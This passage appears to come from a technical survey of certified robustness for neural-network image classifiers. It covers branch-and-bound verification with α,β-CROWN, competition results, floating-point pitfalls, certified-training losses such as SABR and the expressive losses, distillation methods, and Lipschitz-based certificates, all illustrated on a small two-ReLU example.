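The constraints force z = a when s = 1 and z = 0 when s = 0. They are all linear, so the whole network can be written as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. If s can take any value between 0 and 1, the highest possible z is u(a − l)/(u − l). This is the chord from the linear-program relaxation, so dropping the whole-number requirement gives exactly the triangle.

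For given l and u, no method that relaxes each unit separately can improve on the linear program over these triangles. Salman and colleagues call this limit a convex relaxation barrier. On the small network with two ReLUs, the barrier is 0.25, while the true value is 0.5, because the triangles allow z₁ = 0 together with z₂ = 2.25 at the input (1, −1).

A condition on both units can exclude this pair. Adding z₂ − z₁ ≤ 2, the relation used to find the true minimum by hand, to the linear program raises the bound to 0.5. Such an inequality is called a cutting plane because it cuts away part of the relaxed set without removing anything the network can produce. Useful cutting planes are hard to find in a large network because the number of possible combinations is vast.

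### Branch and bound

Most leading verifiers get past the barrier mainly by branch and bound, which divides the problem into cases:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the ball. If it is positive, the input is certified.
2. Otherwise, look for a counterexample with an attack. If the network's actual margin is zero or negative at some point in the ball, stop.
3. Otherwise, pick an unstable ReLU and split the problem in two. In one branch the unit's input is at most zero and its output is 0. In the other, the input is at least zero and the output equals it. Neither branch needs a triangle for this unit.
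4. Bound the margin in each branch. Close the branches with a positive bound, and continue splitting the others.

The input is certified once every branch is closed. The search must end, because each split removes an unstable unit, and the network is linear in a branch where none remain. But k unstable units can lead to 2ᵏ branches, over a million for k = 20, so the method is practical only if most branches close early.

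On the small network, suppose the verifier splits the second unit first. If a₂ is at most zero, the margin is z₁ + 2.5, which is at least 2.5. If a₂ is at least zero, the linear program gives a lower bound of 0.5. The bound for the whole ball is the smaller of the two, 0.5, which is the exact value, so one split is enough.

Splitting the first unit first is less effective. Both branches still have a bound of 0.25 if the verifier keeps the original limits of −1 and 3 for the second unit. After splitting the second unit as well, it has four branches:

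| First unit | Second unit | Bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.5 |
| off | on | 0.5 |
| on | off | 2.5 |
| off | off | 2.5 |

The bound is again 0.5, but reaching it took twice as many branches. Choosing the right unit to split matters far more in a network with thousands of units.

In this example the first bound, 0.25, was already positive, so a verifier would have stopped without splitting. If the network's constant were 2.2 instead of 2.5, the linear program would give a bound of −0.05, and splitting the second unit would prove the true minimum of 0.2. If the constant were 1.9, the true minimum would be −0.1, and running the network on (1, −1) would produce a counterexample.

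### How α,β-CROWN bounds each branch

Solving a linear program for every branch would be slow. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN instead uses CROWN's backward pass, which runs efficiently on graphics processors, and improves the bounds by gradient ascent. The verifier is named after two sets of numbers it optimises.

The α values are the slopes of the lower lines at unstable units. CROWN itself would use a slope of 1 for the first unit of the small network, which gives a bound of 0. For slopes between 0 and 1, the bound as a function of α is

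0.25 − |α − 0.75|

Gradient ascent lowers α from 1 to 0.75 and reaches a bound of 0.25, the same as the linear program. α,β-CROWN also optimises the limits of the hidden units in this way.

The β values account for the splits. Take the branch in which the first unit is off, so that a₁ is at most zero. If the backward pass merely sets this unit's output to zero, the bound drops to −0.5, because the last step still minimises over the whole ball, including points where a₁ is positive. The remedy is to add βa₁ to the lower bound on the margin, with β at least zero. Since a₁ is never positive in this branch, the added term can only lower the expression there, so the bound remains valid for any permitted β. It becomes

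0.25 − |β − 0.75|

and β = 0.75 recovers the linear program's 0.25. The dual in Wong and Kolter's method works on the same principle.

α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes, and it can split nonlinear units other than ReLUs. For smaller networks it can use the mixed-integer program, with limits l and u from its own optimised bounds. Tight limits help there because they narrow the triangles and show that some units are stable and need no switch.

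### Networks that resist verification

Even with these tools, networks from plain adversarial training mostly cannot be verified. De Palma ran a branch-and-bound verifier on four of them, allowing up to 600 seconds per image. The attack in the table is AutoAttack. ImageNet64 is the ImageNet collection of photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

| Data set and radius | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy, first 500 test images |
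|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 25.34% | 0.0% |

Melis and colleagues got a similar result with five adversarially trained networks, including two for MNIST. α,β-CROWN certified none of the first ten images for each network within 1,000 seconds. They report the certified accuracy as about zero, but ten images are too few to establish that. A network with a certified accuracy of 17.4%, De Palma's figure for TinyImageNet, would still fail on all ten about 15% of the time.

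A likely reason is that adversarial training leaves the computed bounds very loose, as Mao and colleagues found when they measured tightness. With loose bounds, more units appear unstable and fewer branches close early.

The difficulty also depends on how the network is written, not only on what it computes. Suppose the input a of a ReLU always lies between 1 and 3, so the unit is stable and outputs a. One can replace it with

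max(0, a − 2) − max(0, 2 − a) + 2

which also equals a but contains two unstable units. Relusplitter, a tool that supplied one of the competition's test sets, exploits this possibility. It rewrites a network so that stable units become unstable while the network's function stays the same, which makes the same property harder to prove.

### What the proofs cost

Networks trained for certification are much easier to verify, but the hardest images still take most of the time. Ladner and colleagues report results for six such networks, each checked on 10,000 test images using α,β-CROWN and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 ran out of time without a result, and these took more than 830 hours in total.

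The time limit can also affect which network looks better. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the standard seven-layer network had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, and the verifier left 6.58% of images undecided. A wider version had a certified accuracy of 60.28%, with 14.33% undecided. If all the undecided images were robust, the wider network would reach 74.61% and the standard one 72.62%, so the measured difference may come partly from the verifier running out of time. At 8/255, only about 1.3% of images timed out on each network, so this uncertainty is much smaller.

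Kaulen and colleagues found that long time limits are often unnecessary for comparing training methods. They look for each method's Pareto front. A network is on the front if no other network from the same method improves standard or certified accuracy without lowering the other. Lowering the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 left the final fronts unchanged. At radius 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for the training method MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. They describe the saving as more than tenfold, but these figures are reductions of about sixfold and sevenfold. On TinyImageNet, keeping the same fronts required a limit of 250 seconds.

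Kaulen and colleagues conclude that research should aim for networks that are quick to verify, rather than extend time limits to gain a few more certificates. Real-time systems are another reason to do this, since branch and bound is, as De Palma acknowledges, too slow to check each input as it arrives. A certified accuracy of 60% describes a test set, and the users of a deployed system would usually not know whether the current input falls within the 60%.

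### How large the networks are now

The annual verification competition best compares current tools, because the organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. It has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) count 8 teams and 25 sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 edition lists 13 tools and 30 sets. α,β-CROWN came first, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

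Verification has become much faster on an old test, the ACAS Xu networks, which are used to tell aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has only 300 hidden units, but verifying their properties originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

Verifiers have had some success on image classifiers with millions of parameters. On two residual networks for CIFAR-100, with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 problems within 100 seconds each. The α,β-CROWN team proposed these problems after removing the images that plain CROWN could certify. The vision transformers tested, which use attention layers instead of relying on convolutions, are still very small, with about 70,000 parameters.

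The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. Its size alone is a poor guide to how difficult the problems are, since some allow a change to a single pixel while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. Changing one pixel moves far fewer units across zero than changing every input value.

The six certified networks also supplied 60 problems, chosen to include easy cases, slow cases and cases that had previously timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. A deliberately simple tool, which runs an attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, found the same number of counterexamples but proved no properties. On these problems, the proofs depended on branch and bound or similar refinements.

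### Rounding errors and wrong proofs

Most verification algorithms model a network's arithmetic with real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation. A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant decimal digits. Near 100 million, the format can represent only multiples of 8.

Because of rounding, a guarantee correctly proved for the small network can fail when the network runs on a computer. Suppose the network obtains its constant of 2.5 by adding 2.5 to 100,000,000 in one layer and subtracting 100,000,000 in the next. In real arithmetic, the constant is still 2.5 and the margin is at least 0.5 throughout the ball. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sum rounds to 100,000,000 and the constant becomes 0. The computed margin at (1, −1) is then −2, so the network assigns the wrong label.

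Using 64-bit numbers in the verifier would not help, because the verifier would compute 2.5 while the deployed 32-bit network still computed 0. The order of operations also matters. Subtracting 100,000,000 before adding 2.5 gives the correct result of 2.5, so two devices that order a sum differently can give the same input different labels. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such extreme numbers, but somebody who supplies a network could insert them deliberately. In ordinary networks, rounding error is most likely to invalidate a proof when the proven margin is barely above zero.

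One remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and to widen the result enough to cover any order of operations used in deployment. PyRAT, one of the competition's tools, is claimed to be sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on ordinary processors. A second remedy is to calculate how far rounding can move the margin and to certify only if the bound exceeds that amount. Both remedies lose some precision, and both must match the arithmetic of the deployed network.

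Rounding complicates counterexamples too. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly within the limits, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output meets the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases may still depend on how the software runs the network.

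Ordinary programming errors are another risk. The organisers recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight tools. α,β-CROWN had one, NeuralSAT had 94 and Agate had 955. Agate's developer reports a late bug in the code that outputs counterexamples. A false counterexample is easy to detect by running the network, but a false proof is usually discovered only when somebody finds a valid counterexample. The α,β-CROWN team therefore contributed a test set with hidden counterexamples that are hard to find with standard attacks.

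The organisers eventually want to require verifiers to produce a proof of each property they report as verified. A separate program could then check the proof without relying on the verifier's code. This would catch errors in the verifier's reasoning, but a proof that assumes real-number arithmetic would still need to allow for rounding in the deployed network.

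## Training on a mixture of attacks and bounds

Training on intervals lowers a network's standard accuracy, while training on attacks leaves the network hard to verify. For CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, Melis and colleagues list standard accuracies of 67.49% for an interval-trained network and 88.67% for an adversarially trained network of the same architecture, but the adversarially trained network can hardly be verified. Losses that combine attacks with intervals now reach about 80% standard accuracy and about 65% certified accuracy at this radius, compared with 56% certified accuracy for intervals alone.

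Part of the interval bound comes from the looseness of the intervals rather than from a weakness of the network. Training on the bound therefore keeps changing the weights even when the network is already robust around a point, such as (1, 0) in the small network with two ReLUs. These changes may switch off units that the network needs for other images, which lowers standard accuracy.

The attack loss does not have this problem, but it depends only on the function the network computes, not on the weights that produce it. Adversarial training therefore does not steer the weights away from arrangements that are hard to verify, such as those Relusplitter creates.

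Stronger verifiers, such as branch and bound, can certify a network whose interval bounds are not nearly exact, so training can leave the network freer to fit the data. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, describe these verifiers as the motivation for combining attacks with bounds.

### Attacks inside the network

*Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunović and Vechev, 2020) introduced COLT (convex layerwise adversarial training). In every iteration, a verifier computes a convex relaxation containing all the values that the network can reach, and an attack searches inside this relaxation for a point that makes verification fail. The network then trains on that point. The attack changes the values of a hidden layer instead of the pixels, so the point may not correspond to any image.

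In the small network, the triangle relaxation allows the hidden outputs z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 2.25, which no input in the ball produces. An attack on the input can lower the margin only to 0.5, but an attack inside the relaxation can lower it to 0.25. COLT uses zonotopes instead of triangles, but the minimum here is the same. Training on points in the relaxation makes the network classify correctly on a larger region than inputs in the ball can reach. A verifier that uses this relaxation has to prove correctness on that whole region.

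On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, Balunović and Vechev reported 78.4% standard and 60.5% certified accuracy. The best concurrent method had 71.5% and 54.0%.

*TAPS* (Mao et al., 2023) also attacks a hidden layer, but it uses intervals to enclose that layer's values. It splits the network into two parts and propagates the input ball through the first part with interval arithmetic, which gives a box of hidden values. Projected gradient descent then searches this box for the point where the second part has the highest loss. The two errors partly cancel, because the intervals overstate the range of hidden values while the attack may understate the worst loss within it.

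The small network is too shallow to benefit. If the split comes after the ReLUs, the box allows any z₁ and z₂ between 0 and 3, and the attack finds z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 3, where the margin is −0.5. Intervals alone give the same margin, because the box already treats the two units as independent. In a deeper network, intervals would lose more precision in the layers after the box, and the attack replaces them in all of those layers.

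Training the first part requires a rule for how the attack's point moves when the box changes. Each hidden unit's lower and upper limits affect only that unit's coordinate of the point. Under the most natural rule, a coordinate on one of its limits moves with that limit, and any other coordinate does not depend on the limits. This rule is valid, but the gradient jumps as soon as a coordinate leaves its limit. Dividing the gradient between the two limits according to distance avoids the jumps, but it still gives the upper limit some influence over a coordinate very close to the lower one.

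Mao and colleagues chose a compromise in which a limit receives a gradient only if the point lies in its half of the interval. If a unit ranges from 0 to 3, a point at 3 passes its full gradient to the upper limit, a point at 2.25 passes half, and a point at 1.5 passes nothing to either limit. De Palma describes this connection between the gradients of the attack and the relaxation as a refinement of COLT.

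TAPS takes much more computation than other mixtures because it runs a separate attack for each class. If an ordinary training step takes time T, the first part of the network takes t of it, and the attack has M steps, Melis and colleagues give the time for K classes as

2t + K(M + 1)(T − t)

With one attack step and a split halfway through the network, this takes 11T for ten classes and 201T for 200. A method that runs one M-step attack and one interval pass takes (M + 2)T regardless of the number of classes, or 3T with one attack step.

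### Intervals on a smaller box

SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in *Certified Training* (2022), uses intervals throughout the network but starts them from a smaller region. It chooses a fraction λ between 0 and 1 and proceeds as follows:

1. Run an attack on the image.
2. Take a box of radius λε and centre it on the attack's point.
3. If part of the box lies outside the ball, move the box to the nearest position where it fits.
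4. Compute the interval bound on the loss over this box.

For the data point (1, 0), the attack moves to (1, −1). With λ = 0.5 the box has radius 0.5, so its centre moves back to (1, −0.5). Within the box, a₁ ranges from −0.5 to 1.5 and a₂ from 0.5 to 2.5. The second unit is now stable, and the interval bound on the margin is 0 − 2.5 + 2.5 = 0, compared with −0.5 for the whole ball. This bound gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693.

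SABR assumes that the worst inputs lie near the point the attack finds, so computing intervals over the rest of the ball would mostly loosen the bounds. Kaulen and colleagues report that SABR also uses ReLU shrinking, which multiplies the intervals by a constant below 1 before each activation. This shifts the emphasis further towards the attack.

*Certified Training* reports that SABR had higher standard and certified accuracy than every earlier certified-training method in all the settings compared. On TinyImageNet, both rose by almost three percentage points. Earlier methods usually did well at either small or large radii, whereas SABR can adapt to the radius by changing λ.

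### Expressive losses

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues generalised this adjustable balance in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023). Let L_adv be the loss at the point an attack finds and L_IBP the interval bound on the loss over the whole ball. A loss with a weight α is expressive if it equals L_adv at α = 0, equals L_IBP at α = 1, and is continuous and never decreases as α goes from 0 to 1.

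SABR meets this definition, with λ as the weight. The paper adds three losses that need no smaller box. MTL-IBP averages the two losses:

(1 − α) L_adv + α L_IBP

Gowal and colleagues had already averaged the interval bound with the ordinary loss on the unchanged image, so the difference is that MTL-IBP uses an attacked image. CC-IBP averages the margins instead and then computes the loss from the result. If m_adv contains the margins at the attack's point and m_IBP the interval bounds on the margins, it uses

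(1 − α) m_adv + α m_IBP

Exp-IBP multiplies powers of the two losses:

L_adv^(1 − α) × L_IBP^α

For the small network at (1, 0), the attack gives a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.474, and the intervals give a margin of −0.5 and a loss of 0.974. With α = 0.5, MTL-IBP averages the two losses and returns 0.724. CC-IBP averages the two margins to get 0, then returns the loss at that margin, 0.693.

| Weight α | MTL-IBP | CC-IBP | Exp-IBP |
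|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| 0.1 | 0.524 | 0.513 | 0.509 |
| 0.5 | 0.724 | 0.693 | 0.680 |
| 1 | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.974 |

On this network, SABR matches CC-IBP at every weight because SABR's bound on the margin is 0.5 − λ. The two differ in general because the intervals of a deep network do not shrink in proportion to the box.

The formulas give similar values here because the interval bound is not very loose. Suppose instead that the attack finds a margin of 2 and the interval bound on it is only −300. With α = 0.01, MTL-IBP returns 3.13, CC-IBP 1.33 and Exp-IBP 0.14. In MTL-IBP, the interval term outweighs the attack term even though its weight is only 0.01. In Exp-IBP, halving the interval loss lowers the combined loss by the same percentage whether the interval loss is 300 or 3.

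This difference matters in deep networks. De Palma and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 for 30 epochs, without the gradual start and long schedule that interval training normally needs. They tuned MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP to maximize the accuracy that intervals alone could certify. Exp-IBP reached almost 20%, while MTL-IBP stayed close to zero. In calculations on a deep toy network, MTL-IBP was almost identical to the attack loss when α was small, and otherwise exploded together with the intervals. The expressive losses all reach roughly the same certified accuracy on the usual seven-layer network with the usual schedule.

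IBP-R, an older mixture, shows why it helps to be able to move all the way to the interval bound. It adds a penalty to the attack loss, the sum of −lu over all unstable units, where l and u are a unit's lower and upper limits. Each term is twice the area of the unit's triangle relaxation. In the small network, where both units range from −1 to 3, the penalty is 3 + 3 = 6. No weight on the penalty turns the loss into the interval bound, so IBP-R is not expressive. In the published CIFAR-10 results that De Palma collects, its certified accuracy is less than two percentage points below that of CC-IBP at 2/255 but almost eight points below at 8/255.

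### Why a mixture is not a bound

The mixtures are not sound bounds on the worst-case loss, because they can fall below it. For the small network at the data point (−1, 0), an attack that starts at that point never moves and returns a margin of 2.5, while the intervals give the true minimum, 1.5. The true worst-case loss is 0.201, but with α = 0.5, MTL-IBP returns 0.140 and CC-IBP returns 0.127. SABR with a half-size box returns 0.079, because both units stay off throughout the smaller box.

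A low value of such a loss therefore does not prove that the network is robust. If the constant in this network were 0.8 instead of 2.5, the margin would be 0.8 at the data point but −0.2 at (0, −1), so the network would not be robust. CC-IBP would still mix the margins to 0.3 and return a loss of 0.554. If the loss were a sound bound, any value below 0.693 would certify robustness.

In some settings, even the attack loss is not a valid lower bound. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma trains on attacks that can move each pixel by up to 2.1 times the radius. The resulting point can lie outside the ball, where the loss may be higher than anywhere inside it.

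The certificates are still sound because the verifier does not use the training loss. If that loss underestimates the worst-case loss, the verifier may certify fewer images, but it will not certify any incorrectly.

### Choosing the weight

The best weight depends strongly on the radius. With CC-IBP on CIFAR-10, De Palma uses α = 0.01 at radius 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255. For SABR, the fraction λ is 0.01 and 0.7 at these radii, respectively. This agrees with the measurements of propagation tightness, which showed that networks need much tighter intervals at the larger radius. The intervals still matter at 2/255 despite the small weights, because the interval bounds can be very large, as in the example with a margin of −300.

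Lowering the weight can raise certified accuracy as well as standard accuracy. Melis and colleagues trained networks on TinyImageNet with eight weights between 0.0005 and 0.05. As the weight fell, standard accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, because the network classified more images correctly, then dropped sharply once the intervals were too loose for the verifier. De Palma found that earlier work had not lowered the weight enough on this data set. Reducing α for CC-IBP from 0.01 to 0.003 improved both standard and certified accuracy.

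Branch and bound produces bounds on the margins, which give an upper bound on the loss that is usually much tighter than the interval bound. A mixture with the right weight α can approximate this bound without running the verifier during training. However, *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* reports that a better approximation does not necessarily train a better network. Researchers therefore have to find α by trial, and each trial ends with a long verification run.

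The attacks can be quite weak. In most settings, the same paper uses a single large step from a random starting point, which puts the attacked image on the boundary of the ball. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it uses eight steps, as in previous work.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two methods from 2026 use knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce what a teacher network computes. Both use adversarially trained teachers, because these are more accurate than certified networks. The teacher's weights stay fixed, and it normally has the same architecture as the student.

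CC-Dist, which De Palma introduced in February 2026, matches the features, meaning the activations just before the last linear layer. Let tᵢ be the teacher's i-th feature on the unchanged image and hᵢ the student's i-th feature on the attacked image. Intervals over the whole ball give limits lᵢ and uᵢ for the student's feature. CC-Dist mixes these limits with the attacked feature, using the same α as CC-IBP:

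lowerᵢ = (1 − α) hᵢ + α lᵢ

upperᵢ = (1 − α) hᵢ + α uᵢ

It then adds up the largest squared distances to the teacher's features and combines the sum with the CC-IBP loss:

R = Σᵢ max { (lowerᵢ − tᵢ)², (upperᵢ − tᵢ)² }

CC-Dist loss = CC-IBP loss + βR

The factor β is 5 divided by the number of features. At α = 0, R compares the teacher's features only with those of the attacked image, and at α = 1 it bounds the distance over the whole ball.

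In the small network, the features are the outputs of the two ReLUs. At the point the attack finds, they are 0 and 2, and the interval limits are 0 and 3 for both. With α = 0.5, the first feature ranges from 0 to 1.5 and the second from 1 to 2.5. If the teacher's features on the unchanged input are both 1, R is 1 + 2.25 = 3.25. The same mixed limits give the CC-IBP margin, 0 − 2.5 + 2.5 = 0, so both terms of the loss depend on them.

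AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues introduced in June 2026, matches the output probabilities that the networks compute from their scores. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities agree. If p is the teacher's output on the unchanged image and q the student's output on the attacked image, the loss is

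(1 − α) KL(p ‖ q) + α L_IBP

The AD-CERT loss has the form of MTL-IBP, with the distillation term in place of the attack loss. Melis and colleagues prove that the distillation term has the same gradient as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as the labels. Suppose the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 for the small network's data point. The student's margin of 0.5 at the attack's point corresponds to a probability of 0.622, so the divergence is 0.199. With α = 0.5, the AD-CERT loss is 0.587.

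The distillation term is smallest when the student's margin at the attack's point is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The ordinary attack loss has no such target and keeps falling as the margin grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother. The target also means that AD-CERT is not strictly an expressive loss. A student with a very large margin throughout the ball has a worst-case loss near zero, but the distillation term is still positive because the student is more confident than the teacher.

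The student must be trained on attacked images to gain the teacher's robustness. Melis and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without any interval term. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities only on unchanged images had 0.52% accuracy under attack, while the teacher had 42.48%. With attacked images as the student's input, the student reached 41.64%.

### Teachers and students compared

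The students are somewhat less accurate than their teachers, but they can be verified. The table gives the results for AD-CERT, with AutoAttack as the attack.

| Data set and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
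| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | student | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The zeros are estimates from only ten images per teacher. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the student's standard accuracy is almost 20 percentage points below the teacher's, but its accuracy under attack is only 5.3 points lower. The verifier certifies nearly every image that the student still classifies correctly under attack, so better verification could raise certified accuracy by less than one point, and any larger improvement would have to come from training.

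CC-Dist shows a similar pattern. At 2/255, its student had 81.55% standard accuracy and 70.71% accuracy under attack, compared with 88.23% and 73.26% for its teacher. To isolate the effect of distillation, De Palma trained six networks with CC-Dist and six with CC-IBP alone. With distillation, mean standard accuracy rose from 79.83% to 81.59% and mean certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. These gains are small but larger than the variation between runs. The estimated time to verify the CIFAR-10 test set also rose, from about 20 hours to about 30.

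Melis and colleagues compared the two distillation methods at 2/255 with the same teacher, training code and verifier. The table also includes De Palma's published results for CC-Dist.

| Method | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT, controlled comparison | 79.21% | 68.38% | 65.20% |
| CC-Dist, controlled comparison | 81.04% | 69.97% | 59.80% |
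| CC-Dist, original publication | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.60% |

AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 5.4 percentage points higher than CC-Dist's in the controlled comparison, but only 0.6 points higher than CC-Dist's published result. Melis and colleagues ran CC-Dist with the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, and they concede that more tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher might narrow the gap. The weight on the intervals and the penalty on weight size were the same as in De Palma's own runs, so they consider the teacher the main remaining difference between the two sets of runs.

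In the controlled comparison, the CC-Dist network withstood AutoAttack on more images than the AD-CERT network, but its certified accuracy was about ten percentage points below its accuracy under attack, compared with three for AD-CERT. The CC-Dist network was therefore harder to verify but not clearly less robust, which may explain its missing certificates. The difference from the published result may also be partly due to the verifiers, because De Palma used another program and allowed up to 600 seconds per image, while Melis and colleagues stopped branch and bound after 400. De Palma also tuned the settings on the images used for the final evaluation, which is common in this field and tends to make results look slightly better than they would on new images.

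De Palma also tried matching the teacher's outputs instead of its features, and certified accuracy at 2/255 fell from 64.60% to 63.65%. Despite the two papers' apparent disagreement about what a student should copy, this drop is not evidence against AD-CERT. De Palma's version applied distillation to margins already mixed with interval bounds, whereas AD-CERT keeps the intervals out of the distillation term.

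A more accurate teacher does not always produce a student with higher certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, De Palma replaced the usual teacher, which had a standard accuracy of 47.18%, with an 18-layer residual network that reached 50.90%. The student's certified accuracy fell from 27.40% to 26.09%. The new teacher had trained for fewer epochs, which may have contributed to the drop. For AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, four teachers whose accuracy under attack ranged from 35.93% to 42.55% produced students with certified accuracies between 35.21% and 35.84%.

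Even a teacher without adversarial training can help AD-CERT. At 8/255, the student reached 35.37% certified accuracy with such a teacher and 35.85% with a robust one, while MTL-IBP, which has no teacher, averaged 35.05%. Some of AD-CERT's small advantage may therefore come from softer labels rather than the teacher's robustness. With CC-Dist at 2/255, however, a teacher without adversarial training lowered certified accuracy to 62.52%, below the 63.50% that CC-IBP reached without a teacher.

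At the larger radius of 8/255, distillation has barely changed certified accuracy. De Palma's averages over six runs are 35.05% with CC-Dist and 34.89% with CC-IBP, a difference well within the variation between runs. Networks designed to have a small Lipschitz constant do better at this radius, so De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits there.

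## Certificates from Lipschitz bounds and from random noise

A certificate needs only a bound on how fast the margin can change, not limits for every unit of the network. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If the margin at a data point is m and the margin's Lipschitz constant is L, moving the input by a distance r lowers the margin by at most Lr, so the label stays the same within a distance of m/L. Controlling the weights of each layer gives such a constant, as does adding random noise to the input many times and taking the most frequent label. Both approaches suit L2 balls best and work on full-size ImageNet photographs.

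### The product of the layers' constants

The Lipschitz constant of a composition of functions is at most the product of their constants. For L2 distances, the constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the weight matrix can lengthen a vector. The constant of a ReLU is 1. In the small network with two ReLUs, the first layer lengthens every vector by a factor of √2, and the last layer's weights, 1 and −1, form a vector of length √2, so the network's constant is at most 2. Dividing the margin at (1, 0), which is 2.5, by this bound gives a certified L2 radius of 1.25. The nearest point with a margin of zero is (1.25, −1.25), at a distance of about 1.27, so the certified radius is only slightly smaller than the true one.

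At (−1, 0) the margin is also 2.5 and the certified radius is again 1.25, but the true distance is 2.47. The margin can fall at a rate of 2 only where both units are on, and both are off at (−1, 0). A single Lipschitz constant for the whole input space does not account for which units are on at each point.

For L-infinity distances, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. This is 2 for both layers, so the product is 4 and the certified radius is 0.625, less than the radius of 1 used so far. The margin's true constant is 2, which would give a radius of 1.25, the exact distance. The product is too large because it ignores the cancellation of x₁ between the two units, just as interval bounds do.

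An L2 certificate can also be converted to an L-infinity certificate, because an L-infinity ball of radius ε fits inside an L2 ball of radius ε√d, where d is the number of inputs. On the small network, the converted radius is 1.25/√2 = 0.88, which is still below 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so the conversion divides the radius by about 55.

### Putting the constant into the loss

The product is a nearly useless bound for a network with ordinary training. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018), Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama trained Wong and Kolter's small MNIST network without any constraint and found that the product was about 40 times their estimate of the true Lipschitz constant. The median certified L2 radius was 0.012.

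Their remedy, Lipschitz-margin training, is to train on the bound. Suppose the whole vector of scores changes by at most Lr in L2 norm when the input moves by r. If the correct class's score falls by a and an incorrect class's score rises by b, then a² + b² is at most (Lr)², so a + b is at most √2 Lr. The method therefore adds √2 Lc to every incorrect class's score before computing the loss, where c is the desired radius. When L is a valid bound, the result is an upper bound on the worst-case loss in the L2 ball of radius c. The small network has a single margin with a Lipschitz constant of 2, so for a radius of 1 the loss uses a margin of 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, which is also the true minimum in that ball.

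The power method estimates a layer's spectral norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the weights and their transpose and rescaling it, which turns the vector towards the direction that the layer stretches most. The weights change little between updates, so training needs only one such step per update, which takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch. The estimate can be slightly too low during training, but one can compute a valid upper bound once the weights are final.

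On the MNIST network, training raised the median certified radius to 1.02, slightly more than the change of 0.97 that an attack typically needed to fool the ordinary network. The product was now only 1.42 times the estimated true constant, so training had tightened the bound as well as smoothed the network. However, a radius of 1.02 covers an L-infinity change of only 0.036 per pixel, and Wong and Kolter had certified more than 94% of digits at 0.1. On a 16-layer residual network for SVHN, the median certified radius was just 0.029. Raising it to 0.08 required changing the architecture and lowered standard accuracy from 96% to 86%.

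### A class for inputs without a certificate

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) introduced GloRo, a method that adds an extra class meaning "cannot certify". GloRo computes this class's score by adding ε times the Lipschitz constant of the margin over each rival to that rival's score, then taking the highest result. The predicted label stands only if its score is higher. If the correct label in the small network scores 2.5 and the rival scores 0, the extra class scores 2 at an L2 radius of 1, so the label stands. At a radius of 1.3, the extra class scores 2.6, so the network outputs "cannot certify".

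Training uses ordinary cross-entropy, and the extra class is never the correct label, so the network incurs a high loss on any image it labels correctly but cannot certify.

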